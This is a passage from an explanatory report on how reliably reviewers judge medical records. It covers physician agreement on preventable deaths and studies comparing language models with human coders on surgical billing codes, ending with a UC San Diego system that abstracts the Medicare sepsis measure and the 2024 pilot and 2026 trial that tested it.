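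*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), a larger analysis apparently of the same project's reviews, found wide differences between individual physicians. It covers 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians. The two physicians were in extreme disagreement about 971 cases, more than the 757 in which both found an adverse event. Even after statistical adjustment, one physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% of records and another in 43.7%. Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for failures to diagnose or treat. An infection leaves traces in the chart, but to recognise a missed diagnosis a reviewer has to work out what a competent physician would have done.

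Judging whether a death was preventable requires the same kind of reasoning. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) note in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* that published estimates of the preventable share of hospital deaths range from 6% to 27%. Changing the cut-off within a single set of reviews can therefore move the estimate across most of that range.

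*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) later reanalysed these deaths along with 191 from England and Wales. The reliability of a single review, or the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between the deaths, was 0.23 in the US data and 0.27 in the British data. Differences in how harsh reviewers were overall accounted for another 17% and 14% of the variation, respectively. Most of the rest was unpredictable, in that a reviewer who was lenient on most deaths could be severe on one that colleagues thought unavoidable.

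Such noise inflates the number of apparent failures. When few deaths are preventable, a high rating is more likely to come from one reviewer's unusual opinion than from a truly preventable death. In both countries, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated noise, the share of deaths in those categories fell below 1%.

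Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) also found a contrast between finding an injury and judging it, in a Dutch hospital. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, they had a committee reassess 50 deaths it had judged some years before. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, kappa was 0.66 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.03 for whether it was preventable, though the second figure is based on about 11 events and its confidence interval reaches 0.55. When the same specialist presented the case both times, kappa for preventability was 0.64. The paper reports 57% agreement for those cases, which must be an error, since kappa can't exceed percent agreement. Its other figures imply 10 matches in 12 cases, or 83%. The specialists seem to have differed in how they judged preventability, but each was fairly consistent over time.

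### Explicit and implicit criteria

Explicit criteria tell the reviewer which facts decide the answer, as the Geisinger manual did. Under implicit criteria, the reviewer decides by professional judgement. Most of the physicians who judged negligence and preventability did structured implicit reviews, in which a form or guidelines direct the reviewer to particular parts of the record but do not determine the verdict.

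Structured review methods alone have not produced high agreement. In *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care*, physicians who used structured methods to assess the care of heart patients had chance-corrected agreement of 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the item. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis in which peer assessments had an average weighted kappa of 0.31.

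Reviewers tend to judge what happened to the patient more reliably than how well the staff worked. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, five judgements about outcomes had a reliability above 0.40, and no judgement about the process of care did. Individual reviewers were biased, and physicians differed systematically from nurse practitioners. The reviewers also could not tell well-managed cases from badly managed ones.

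An agreed medical standard seems to help with that last problem. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, collected 496 structured implicit reviews of 70 patients' records. The reliability of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where the evidence for good practice is well developed, and between 0.16 and 0.26 for chronic lung disease and a group of acute conditions, where the evidence is weaker. Reliability was higher for diabetes because reviewers could see more differences in quality between patients, not because their judgments were less noisy or biased. Reliability therefore depends partly on the cases, and the same reviewers would look less reliable at a hospital where every patient received similar care.

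Klein and colleagues think the lack of a clear definition caused the disagreement about preventability. Their committee called an event preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it, but it had no rules for deciding which measures to consider. With hindsight, there is nearly always something that staff could have done. A stricter definition, such as a checklist, would probably raise agreement, but reviewers could then record only the failures the checklist's writers foresaw, and they would have to count a harmless omission as a failure even when any physician would excuse it.

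### Training and discussion

Training helps most with finding and recording facts. In Ontario, the abstractors' kappa over time was 0.76 for visits before the clinics adopted the asthma programme and 0.82 for visits six months into it. To and colleagues suggested that continuing training and growing familiarity explained the difference, but the notes from before the programme may also have been harder to abstract.

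The evidence is weaker for judgements of care. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, physicians with more reviewing experience tended to agree more. But the British reviewers of hospital deaths, who had a day and a half of training with practice cases in between, were only about as reliable as the Americans, who had one day. The trainers wanted to prevent disagreements caused by misunderstanding the form or overlooking a page, not to settle differences of opinion. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large review of deaths in England, combined training with a standard form and expert advice, and still achieved only moderate reliability.

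Discussing a case makes reviewers agree more with each other, but it may not make them agree more with reviewers outside the discussion. In an American experiment that Klein and colleagues cite, 13 physicians reviewed records of patients with dangerous laboratory results, discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. Reliability on whether medical care had caused the problem rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. The Dutch committee reproduced its findings of adverse events better than that, but its test largely compared members' judgments with their own earlier ones.

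Agreement after discussion is a poor measure of reliability, because another pair of reviewers might have settled the same disagreements differently. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, a nurse who independently checked 35 records agreed with the original review on 30 of them (kappa 0.59). After an in-depth review, agreement rose to all 35.

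At the São Paulo meetings, by contrast, board members rated sample charts shown on a screen by holding up coloured cards, argued about their differences and agreed how to apply the criteria. They then rated later records alone. Agreement rose on those records, which is better evidence that discussion helps than consensus on the discussed cases would be, because the members had to apply what they had learned to new charts.

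### Averaging several reviewers

Adding reviewers is the most predictable way to raise reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula follows from splitting the variation in ratings into real differences between cases (the signal) and noise. Averaging k ratings leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by k.

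If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.25, close to the figure for preventable deaths, a quarter of the variation in ratings is signal and three quarters is noise. Averaging the ratings of 12 reviewers reduces the noise to a quarter of the signal and raises reliability to (12 × 0.25) / (1 + 11 × 0.25), or 0.8. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also give 12 as the number of reviews needed to judge, with a reliability of 0.8, whether a particular death was preventable. Most estimates of preventable deaths in US hospitals use one to three reviewers per case, according to Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007). Three reviewers would reach a reliability of only 0.5.

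An estimate for a whole hospital needs fewer reviews per death because the noise also averages out across deaths. An audit that holds one physician responsible for one case can't average across deaths. At the 28 minutes per chart that the nursing-home auditors spent, 12 reviews would take more than five and a half hours.

The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite evidence that physicians judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly, and every reviewer of a hospital death knows the patient died. If 12 reviewers share that bias, their average score will be more consistent than one reviewer's score but still too harsh. Running one model grader 12 times has a similar weakness, since a grader that misreads a rule is likely to misread it on every run.

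## Language models and outside auditors coding the same operations

Several teams have given language models and professional coders the same surgical records. Coding an operation differs from coding an office visit because a surgeon may perform several procedures in one session, each with its own code. The coder has to find every procedure in the operative report (the surgeon's account of the operation) and then work out which ones the surgeon may bill separately under the rules.

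### Plastic surgery reports in three tiers

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Current Procedural Terminology Coding in Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery* appeared in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* on 15 July 2026. The study used 120 operative reports, 40 at each of three levels of complexity, according to *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026), an account by the trade site HCC Buddy. Three general-purpose models, an outside medical auditing service and Procode each coded every report. Procode is a language model that its maker trained further on about 55,000 operative reports. Two plastic surgeons and two senior billing specialists set the reference standard by consensus.

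A set of codes counted as correct only if it contained every code in the reference and no others. These are the shares of reports that each coded correctly:

| | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All 120 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procode | 100% | 80% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Outside auditors | 65% | 40% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
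| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5% | 21.7% |

Of the 120 reports, the auditors coded 51 correctly, GPT-5 coded 43 and Procode coded 104. The gap between the auditors and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, and on the simplest reports they were only one report apart. Procode's lead over the auditors is far too large to be due to chance.

The overall figures also depend on the tiers being equal in size. In a practice where 80% of operations needed only one or two codes and the rest were split evenly between the other tiers, the auditors would have scored about 58% and GPT-5 about 55%.

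### Exact match and code-by-code scoring

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a set that is nearly right. Suppose a coder works through three operations, with letters standing for the codes:

| Operation | Reference codes | Coder's codes | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | Yes |
| 2 | C, D, E | C, D | No |
| 3 | F, G, H, I | F, G, H, J | No |

By exact match the coder scores 33%. But the coder found 7 of the 9 reference codes, a recall of 78%, and 7 of the 8 codes the coder assigned were right, a precision of 88%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 82%:

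F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments*, a preprint, tested three models on 33 orthopaedic notes. The accompanying case-by-case record, *HCPCS/CPT Code Analysis Report*, uses the second scoring method and gives precision, recall and F1 for each note. For the repair of a torn Achilles tendon, OpenAI's model gave the single correct code on all three runs and scored 100% on each measure. The two scoring methods would usually give the same result when a note has only one correct code.

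The gap between the methods widens as the number of codes grows. If a coder gets each code right with probability p, independently of the others, and adds no extra codes, the chance of getting a whole set of n codes right is pⁿ. A coder who gets 90% of individual codes right would get 81% of two-code sets right, but 66% of four-code sets.

The same formula can be run backwards to estimate accuracy per code in the plastic surgery study. The estimates below treat every report in the top tier as having exactly four codes, so they are somewhat low for that tier:

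| | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procode | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Outside auditors | 65–81% | 74% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 63–79% | 69% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63–79% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48–69% | 50% | 47% |

By this rough estimate, the auditors were about as accurate per code on the hardest reports as on the others, and their fall from 65% to 22.5% is mostly because the hardest reports needed more codes. GPT-5 and Gemini, however, did get worse at individual codes. HCC Buddy attributes the general models' steep drop to rules that are not in the operative report, such as which procedures count as part of a larger one.

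The study used exact match because an insurer may deny a bill with a missing or extra code. This standard is sensible for bills, but it makes the professionals look worse than the code-by-code review they normally face. The standard does not explain why Procode did so much better when scored the same way.

### How much weight the vendor's result can bear

Six of the study's eight authors are affiliated with Procode's maker. Plastic Surgery Practice's *Procode Secures $10 Million to Grow AI-Powered Surgical Billing Platform* reports that the company highlighted the study when it announced new funding, and quotes a cofounder as saying that such AI can "reliably outperform both humans and generic models". The company also gains from fuller billing, because it is paid only when its clients are. An independent team has more reason to look for cases where the tool fails, though these interests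 don't make the figures wrong.

The test reports came from the vendor's own pool of data, although the company had held them out of training. A model trained on that pool could have learned its surgeons' phrasing and coding habits, which the outside auditors may have been seeing for the first time. The tool could be much less accurate on another practice's reports.

In other kinds of billing, a model's score can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, a model trained to code radiology reports had an F1 of 88.6% on the full validation set and 70.3% on a smaller, harder sample of real reports. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes a hospital coding model whose F1 was 71% over all admissions but 57.9% when the many routine dialysis sessions were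 excluded.

Each contestant coded every report in a single pass, and HCC Buddy considers it unfair that the auditors could not ask the surgeon questions, as working coders can. The objection is fair when deciding who should prepare the bill, but it matters less for a claim audit, where the reviewer usually has to decide from the documents the provider sent.

The scoring also ignored modifiers, the two characters added to a code to show the insurer, for example, that the surgeon operated on both sides of the body. HCC Buddy calls them the part of surgical coding most likely to cause a denial. Ignoring them can only have raised the scores, so even Procode's 86.7% is probably higher than the share of its bills that would have been fully correct.

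The general models worked without coding rules or examples, whereas Procode had been trained for the task. The commercial product also checks its codes against national billing edits, according to Pennic (2026) in *Procode Secures $10M to Scale AI-Powered Surgical Revenue Cycle Management*. The study therefore does not show how much of Procode's lead over GPT-5 would remain if GPT-5 had the rules too.

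### What happens when a general model gets the rules

A German experiment tested exactly that kind of help. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, gave GPT-5 reports of 100 operations at Leipzig's university hospital to remove meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. GPT-5 had to assign codes from OPS, the German procedure catalogue, and a case counted as correct only if the main procedure and all the applicable supplementary codes were right. The team ran each case with five different sets of supporting documents:

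| Documents given to GPT-5 | Cases correct | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 105 |
| The official catalogue | 44% | 51 |
| Sample phrases from 50 other reports, with their codes | 70% | 2 |
| Written rules for the commonest codes | 79% | 8 |
| All three | 86% | 6 |

A hallucinated code here is one that does not exist or does not match the procedure. The 662-page catalogue halved the number of hallucinations but did not get a single extra case right on balance. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because it lists codes without explaining how to apply them. (The paper counts 66 wrongly coded reports in each of the first two rows, where 44 correct ones would leave 56, so one of those figures is a slip.)

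The improvement from 44% to 86% came without any change to the model. It may not carry over to a whole surgical department, because a short set of rules can cover one type of operation far more easily than hundreds. The reference standard was the hospital's own final coding, and the sample phrases came from the same hospital, so GPT-5 may have partly learned local coding habits.

The team's earlier study of the same operations, *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (2025), found that the surgeons' own codes were right in 69% of cases. GPT-5 with all the documents did better, under stricter scoring. But the surgeons were not professional coders, and the hospital's coders helped set the reference standard and were not tested against the model.

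### A hospital's own coders

*Large Language Models Outperform Human Coders in Neurotology Operative Note Coding*, by Younan, Jiam and colleagues, compared a language model with professional coders at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and no company was using the result to sell a product. The study used 124 consecutive notes from neurotology, the surgery of the inner ear and the nearby skull. The hospital's language model and its central coding team coded each note independently. Surgeon reviewers, who did not know who had assigned the codes, set the reference standard from professional coding guidelines.

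The model was right on 86.3% of notes and the coders on 49.2%. The notes were consecutive, so nobody could select easy or hard ones, and the coders were the team that handles the hospital's bills. For both reasons, this is better evidence than the plastic surgery study, although it comes from one small specialty. Younan and colleagues point out that a central team handling many specialties may lack depth in a technically complex one, so coders who work only on ear surgery might have done much better.

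The coders' errors all involved missing or incorrect codes, and on average they left out 5.04 relative value units, the units that determine payment. Younan and colleagues estimate that these omissions cost the five-surgeon division $145,178 a year. The model's errors were a mix of missing and extra codes, and its average was 0.27 units too high. An insurer would worry more about the extra codes, because they lead to overpayment. The 0.27 average does not show how many extra codes there were, since extra and missing codes offset each other.

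### Visit-level codes and newer models

Oracle's work on office visits points to the same conclusion as the Leipzig experiment. Nassar and colleagues split the task into steps. Their system classifies the visit type and grades the three elements of decision making, then uses separate prompts to check each grade against a list of common errors. The system takes the majority answer of three runs, and ordinary software applies the two-of-three rule.

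On 99 test visits, the full system matched the in-house expert's code about 34 percentage points more often than a simple prompt did. A single prompt with fuller information and step-by-step reasoning gained 29 of those points. The paper does not report the simple prompt's accuracy, so the full system's accuracy is unknown. The paper also gives no professional coder's score on the test visits for comparison.

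The test may also have leaked answers to the model. The system looks up similar visits, with the expert's worked answers, in a store that includes the test visits, according to the paper. Unless the team excluded each visit from its own search, the model could sometimes have found the answer there. A leak can't account for most of the gain, since a version that used no looked-up examples still came out about 30 points ahead.

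All three general models in the plastic surgery study date from 2025. Results for later ones are available on a different task, assigning diagnosis codes to whole hospital stays. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a benchmark of 2,755 patient records, had these scores on 29 October 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.8% |
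| GPT-5 | 49.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 44.1% |

The best score is 13 points above the best of the three older models, but progress has been uneven, and GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5. Most errors were diagnoses the model missed altogether. Two certified coders annotated each record independently and then settled their differences. Vals AI gives no score for either coder's first answers, which would have been the natural way to compare the models with humans.

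Scores on one coding task are a poor guide to scores on another. On 90 hand-surgery charts, three older chatbots got 91.5% of procedure codes right but only 23.9% of diagnosis codes, according to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT*.

### Assigning a code and auditing one

In all these studies, the model or coder started from the record and chose the codes, whereas a claim auditor starts from codes that someone has already billed.

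An auditor can check a bill by coding the record again and failing the bill if the codes differ. With this method, an auditor who miscodes a record will fail a correct bill. If surgeons had billed all 120 plastic surgery reports exactly as the expert panel coded them, the outside auditors would have failed 69 correct bills, a false-alarm rate of 57.5%. The rate would have been 64% for GPT-5 and 13% for Procode.

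Coding errors also have different effects in an audit than in billing. UCSF's coders tended to leave codes out, which doesn't harm the insurer when they prepare the bill. But if they audited a correct bill by recoding it, the codes they missed would look like overbilling. A grader that tends to add codes may instead accept an unsupported code on a bill because it added the same one.

The other way is to take each billed code and ask whether the record supports it. This is usually easier, since the reviewer knows what to look for. A model that only confirms or rejects billed codes also cannot invent codes that do not exist, which made up more than half of GPT-5's hallucinations in the Leipzig experiment. Lehmann and colleagues mention confirming codes as a possible improvement. The reviewer still needs the rules. A bill may be wrong even if the report describes the procedure, because the payment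 for a larger procedure already covers it.

Checking only what is on the bill misses omissions, and reviewing only some disagreements can also make an audit one-sided. Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, in *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, compared coding software with human coders on 18,515 stays at a Belgian hospital. Their codes led to the same payment group in 10,312 stays, or 56%. Professional coders then reviewed 2,563 cases in which the software had coded a more severe illness, and judged many of its additional diagnoses valid. They did not review the cases in which it had coded a less severe illness, so the review could find diagnoses missed by the human coders but not those missed by the software.

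Those coders could also see the software's answer. Seeing an answer first can bias a reviewer towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. An anchored reviewer would approve codes they would not have chosen from the record alone, and the miss rate would rise. UCSF avoided this problem in its reference standard by blinding the surgeons.

Anchoring is hard to detect afterwards, as in Oracle's billing data. The professional coders had seen each physician's code, and anchoring on it may explain some of their disagreement with the in-house expert. But coders working independently on office visits also disagree about half the time. To separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement, an evaluator could give some coders the note with the bill and others the note alone, or put known errors on the bills and count how many the coders miss.

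The same experiment would work for a model grader, because its prompt in an audit also contains the billed code. It would also work for the arrangement that Younan and colleagues and Heirman and colleagues both recommend, in which a model drafts the codes and people check them. The coder then audits the model's work, and the accuracy that the coder and the model each achieved alone does not predict how many of the model's errors the coder would catch.

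## Automated abstraction of the Medicare sepsis measure

Hospitals also abstract charts to report on the quality of their own care. Medicare's sepsis measure is one of the hardest to abstract, and a team at the University of California, San Diego has built a system around a language model to do it. The team first compared the system's abstractions with those the hospital had already submitted, then used the system in a randomised trial.

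### What SEP-1 requires

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since October 2015, CMS has required US hospitals to report how often they gave sepsis patients a fixed set of tests and treatments on time. The measure is called the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle, or SEP-1. A hospital abstracts about 20 charts a month and classifies each as pass, fail or out of measure. A case is out of measure if, for example, the patient never met the criteria for severe sepsis or was receiving only comfort care.

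The abstractor first has to find "time zero", the moment severe sepsis began. Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, list three things that must appear in the record within six hours of each other:

- a note that someone suspected or confirmed an infection
- at least two signs of inflammation, such as a high temperature or a fast heart rate
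- at least one sign of organ dysfunction, such as low blood pressure or a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L.

Time zero is when the last of the three appears. A clinician's explicit note of severe sepsis or septic shock also counts.

The deadlines run from that point. Within three hours the hospital must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics, according to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. If the patient's blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4, the hospital must also give 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. If the first lactate was above 2, it must repeat the test within six hours. Septic shock, the most severe form, brings further requirements, and a case fails if the hospital misses any required step.

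Suppose a patient has a temperature of 38.6°C and a heart rate of 112 at 10:00, and a lactate of 2.6 at 10:40. A physician writes "possible pneumonia" at 11:30, and a nurse gives antibiotics at 14:10. Time zero is 11:30, the deadline is 14:30, and the antibiotics were on time. But if a second abstractor finds a note from 10:50 that mentions a likely chest infection, the deadline moves to 13:50 and the case fails.

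These verdicts affect hospitals' income. Medicare holds back 2% of each hospital's basic inpatient payments, about $1.9 billion in all for fiscal year 2027, and redistributes the money according to hospitals' scores on a set of measures. SEP-1 is one of six safety measures in the set and will stay there through 2032, according to *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. It is also the only measure in Medicare's 2026 inpatient manual that hospitals still have to abstract from charts, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025).

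The full abstraction has 63 steps. At UC San Diego, an outside vendor's analysts, who had no clinical training, made the first determination. Nurses then reviewed it, and a physician made the final decision. UC San Diego Health said in press statements that the manual work took several reviewers weeks (2024) and that it took months for a few cases (2026), but neither of the team's papers timed it.

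### How often abstractors agree on SEP-1

Rhee and colleagues studied 80 qualifying cases from three teaching hospitals. At each hospital, the official SEP-1 abstractor and two clinicians reviewed the cases independently. All three put time zero within a minute of each other in only 29 cases (36%), within an hour in 59%, and within three hours in 68%. When they disagreed, the median gap between the clinicians and the official abstractor was 40 minutes.

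Kappa for pass or fail was 0.39 among all three reviewers and 0.28 between the two clinicians. The official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases, and the stricter clinicians, one at each hospital, together passed 9. Agreement on time zero was 16% when sepsis began after admission and 45% when it began in the emergency department or on the first day. A patient who has been in hospital for some time may have dozens of progress notes, many copied from earlier ones, and the abstractor has to find the first mention of infection.

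The clinicians had only an hour's training, which may have lowered agreement. But *Inter-rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock* (2018) found similar agreement among people who abstracted the measure for their hospitals. A lead abstractor repeated 580 local abstractions from one health system and matched every relevant element in 67% of them, with a kappa of 0.40. The most common discrepancy was again the time at which severe sepsis began. On average, the second abstraction raised a site's monthly compliance by only 1%, but the changes ranged from a 49% decrease to a 40% increase. Changes that large matter because Medicare scores each hospital separately.

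Some of this disagreement would remain even with more careful reading, because abstractors have to decide whether a clinician really suspected infection and whether a failing organ was a new problem. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* found that intensive-care specialists disagree about the same questions.

### How the UC San Diego system works

Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, describe a system in which ordinary software controls the process and consults a language model only when it needs information from written notes:

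1. The system retrieves the patient's record in a standard format for exchanging health data. That format lacks the times at which staff gave drugs, so the system takes those from a separate interface belonging to Epic, the company that makes the hospital's records software.
2. Fixed rules search the vital signs and laboratory results for inflammation and organ failure.
3. A program works through SEP-1's 63-step flowchart, which the team had translated into computer code.
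4. When a step depends on the notes, the system cuts them into pieces of 1,000 characters and selects the six pieces closest in meaning to the question. It puts these into a prompt with Medicare's guidance and some worked examples, and the language model answers.
5. The program combines that answer with the structured data, chooses one of the values that SEP-1 allows, and moves to the next step.
6. The result is a completed abstraction with a verdict. It appears on a web page where a reviewer can change any answer.

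The paper lists 31 questions, and the language model helped answer 15 of them. The rest, such as when someone drew blood for the first lactate test, needed only structured data. For each question about the notes, the model received at most about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. If the search step did not select the note that mentioned an infection, the model could not find it.

The pilot used SOLAR 10.7B, a freely available model small enough to fit on a single graphics card, so patient data could stay inside the hospital's protected cloud. The team did not train the model further for the task.

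### The 2024 pilot

The team ran the system on 100 abstractions that UC San Diego had reported to CMS for January to May 2022. The system's verdict matched the submitted one in 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Three separate runs gave identical verdicts.

With a sample of 100 cases, the 90% agreement rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The usual approximation therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which is safer when a rate is close to 100%, gives 82.4% to 95.1%. Neither interval accounts for differences between hospitals, and all the cases came from one health system.

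A physician who chairs the hospital's sepsis committee then re-examined the ten disagreements:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractor did not count a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, in a patient with chronic kidney disease | 1 | System |
| Abstractor missed organ failure shown by a blood-clotting test | 1 | System |
| Time at which the notes documented infection | 3 | System in 2, abstractor in 1 |
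| System was too quick to find palliative care | 1 | Abstractor |
| System was too quick to accept a reason for late blood cultures | 1 | Abstractor |
| System lacked data, such as blood pressure from a line in an artery | 3 | Abstractor |

The system was right in four cases and the abstractor in six. If both were right in the other 90, the system got 94 verdicts right and the submitted abstractions got 96, a difference far too small to show which is better. The physician checked a random nine of those 90 and found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out a shared error rate of up to about 34%.

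Three of the system's six errors came from missing data rather than from misreading the notes. The team later added the missing fields, which should prevent those errors. A fair test of the improved system would need new cases, though, because the team used the original ones to find the faults.

The system also agreed with the abstractors less often on the harder cases, which were those with a pass or fail. The abstractors had placed 62 of the 100 cases out of measure and given the other 38 a pass or fail. The system placed 61 out of measure, failed 20 and passed 19. Given these totals, between five and nine of the ten disagreements must have been among the 38 cases, so agreement on them was between 76% and 87%.

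The pilot's kappa of 0.82 is not directly comparable with the kappa of 0.39 for the reviewers in Rhee's study, who judged only cases that qualified for the measure. A direct comparison would require two people to abstract the same 100 charts independently.

The paper reports even higher agreement on individual questions, at 97 to 100 out of 100, but these figures count a wrong answer only if it led to a different verdict. They also include charts in which the question never came up. Only six manual abstractions reached the question of whether low blood pressure had persisted after fluids. The system's answer to that question caused one disagreement, so the paper reports 99% agreement on it.

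### The 2026 trial

Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether quick feedback from the system would raise compliance. The trial ran from December 2024 to July 2025 in UC San Diego's two emergency departments. It was cluster randomised, meaning that the team randomly assigned 66 senior physicians, 33 to each group, and then counted results among their patients.

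In the feedback group, the system assessed every sepsis patient at discharge. Physicians whose care passed received a congratulatory email. The others received a summary of the case, the reason it failed, and advice on improving the care or the documentation. Sometimes the director of the hospital's sepsis programme also phoned them. Physicians in the comparison group received the same kind of feedback only if their case was in the monthly sample of 20 for CMS, and it typically arrived three or four months after discharge.

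Some physicians left or had no eligible patients, so the analysis covered 30 physicians with 180 patients in the feedback group and 23 physicians with 121 patients in the comparison group. Compliance was 82.9% with quick feedback and 70.1% without it. After allowing for the grouping of patients by physician, the team estimated a gain of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4).

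The steps on which cases failed show where the gain came from. The percentages here leave out nine patients whom the trial did not count as a pass or a fail:

| | Quick feedback | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 145 (82.9%) | 82 (70.1%) |
| Failed on fluids | 3 (1.7%) | 16 (13.7%) |
| Failed on any other step | 27 (15.4%) | 19 (16.2%) |

Nearly all of the difference in compliance is in the fluid step. A physician can pass this step without giving the full 30 ml per kilogram by documenting a good reason, such as heart failure. Among patients for whom the trial reports the volume, 74.0% in the feedback group and 66.7% in the comparison group received the full amount, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues accept that the gain in compliance may come from better documentation, which can raise a hospital's score without changing the patient's treatment.

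The trial found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days (13.9% with quick feedback and 10.7% without) or in intensive-care admissions, though it was too small to settle either question. Passing SEP-1 may not be a good indicator of survival. According to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, patients whose care failed the measure tended to be older and have more complicated illnesses, and after researchers accounted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality.

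The trial's design also has weaknesses. A physician commenting on the paper by Boussina and colleagues on McMaster University's KT+ site warned that participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced which patients they took on. The team attributes the uneven numbers of patients to shift patterns and departures. Knowledge of the groups could also have affected the compliance verdicts. Three members of the study team reviewed the cases and made the final decisions, including the sepsis director who phoned physicians in the feedback group. Reviewers disagree enough on SEP-1 that even a slight bias could matter.

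The team registered the trial retrospectively, at the journal's request. UC San Diego Health disclosed that three team members, including the first author, hold equity in Clairyon, a digital health start-up, and that an award to Clairyon partly funded the study.

### Accurate abstraction and faster feedback

The trial's main result concerns the effect of feedback, and it would support the same conclusion if people had done all the abstraction. An earlier review cited in the trial paper found that auditing clinicians and telling them the results raised compliance with desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points across many settings. The language model made it practical to assess every patient at discharge instead of a small sample months later.

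The gain also does not show which part of the feedback worked. Physicians in the feedback group heard about their cases sooner, heard about more of them and sometimes spoke to the sepsis director. A trial could isolate the model's effect by giving all physicians equally fast feedback, some from human abstractors and some from the model without human checks.

The evidence for accuracy is that the system and the expert reviewers agreed 92% of the time. If that figure covers all 301 patients, its confidence interval would be roughly 88% to 95%. The result is close to the pilot's 90%, although the team had since switched to another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and now took the majority answer of three runs.

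The 92% is in some respects weaker evidence of accuracy than the pilot's figure. The reviewers checked the system's verdicts rather than abstracting the charts afresh, so anchoring could have raised agreement. They reviewed only cases that qualified for the measure, so they had less chance to catch patients the system had wrongly excluded. The team also kept improving the system during the trial in response to the reviewers' findings, so the figure does not describe one fixed version on unseen cases. However, the trial was the harder test in that all its cases qualified for the measure, whereas most of the pilot's did not.

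The system's errors probably did little damage in the trial because, according to UC San Diego Health, notifications went first to the emergency department's leaders for evaluation and then to the treating team. Errors matter more in official reporting, where a wrong verdict changes the hospital's score. UC San Diego now also uses the system for official reporting, in place of the outside vendor, with people checking the output. The trial paper cites only unpublished data for this change.

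Assessing patients at discharge also means selecting them differently. Hospitals normally identify sepsis cases for CMS by billing codes, which are often not ready at discharge, so the trial used clinicians' diagnoses instead. Of the 301 patients, 276 (91.7%) later received a billing code for sepsis. The other 25 would not have been candidates for the official sample.

### Evidence from other hospitals

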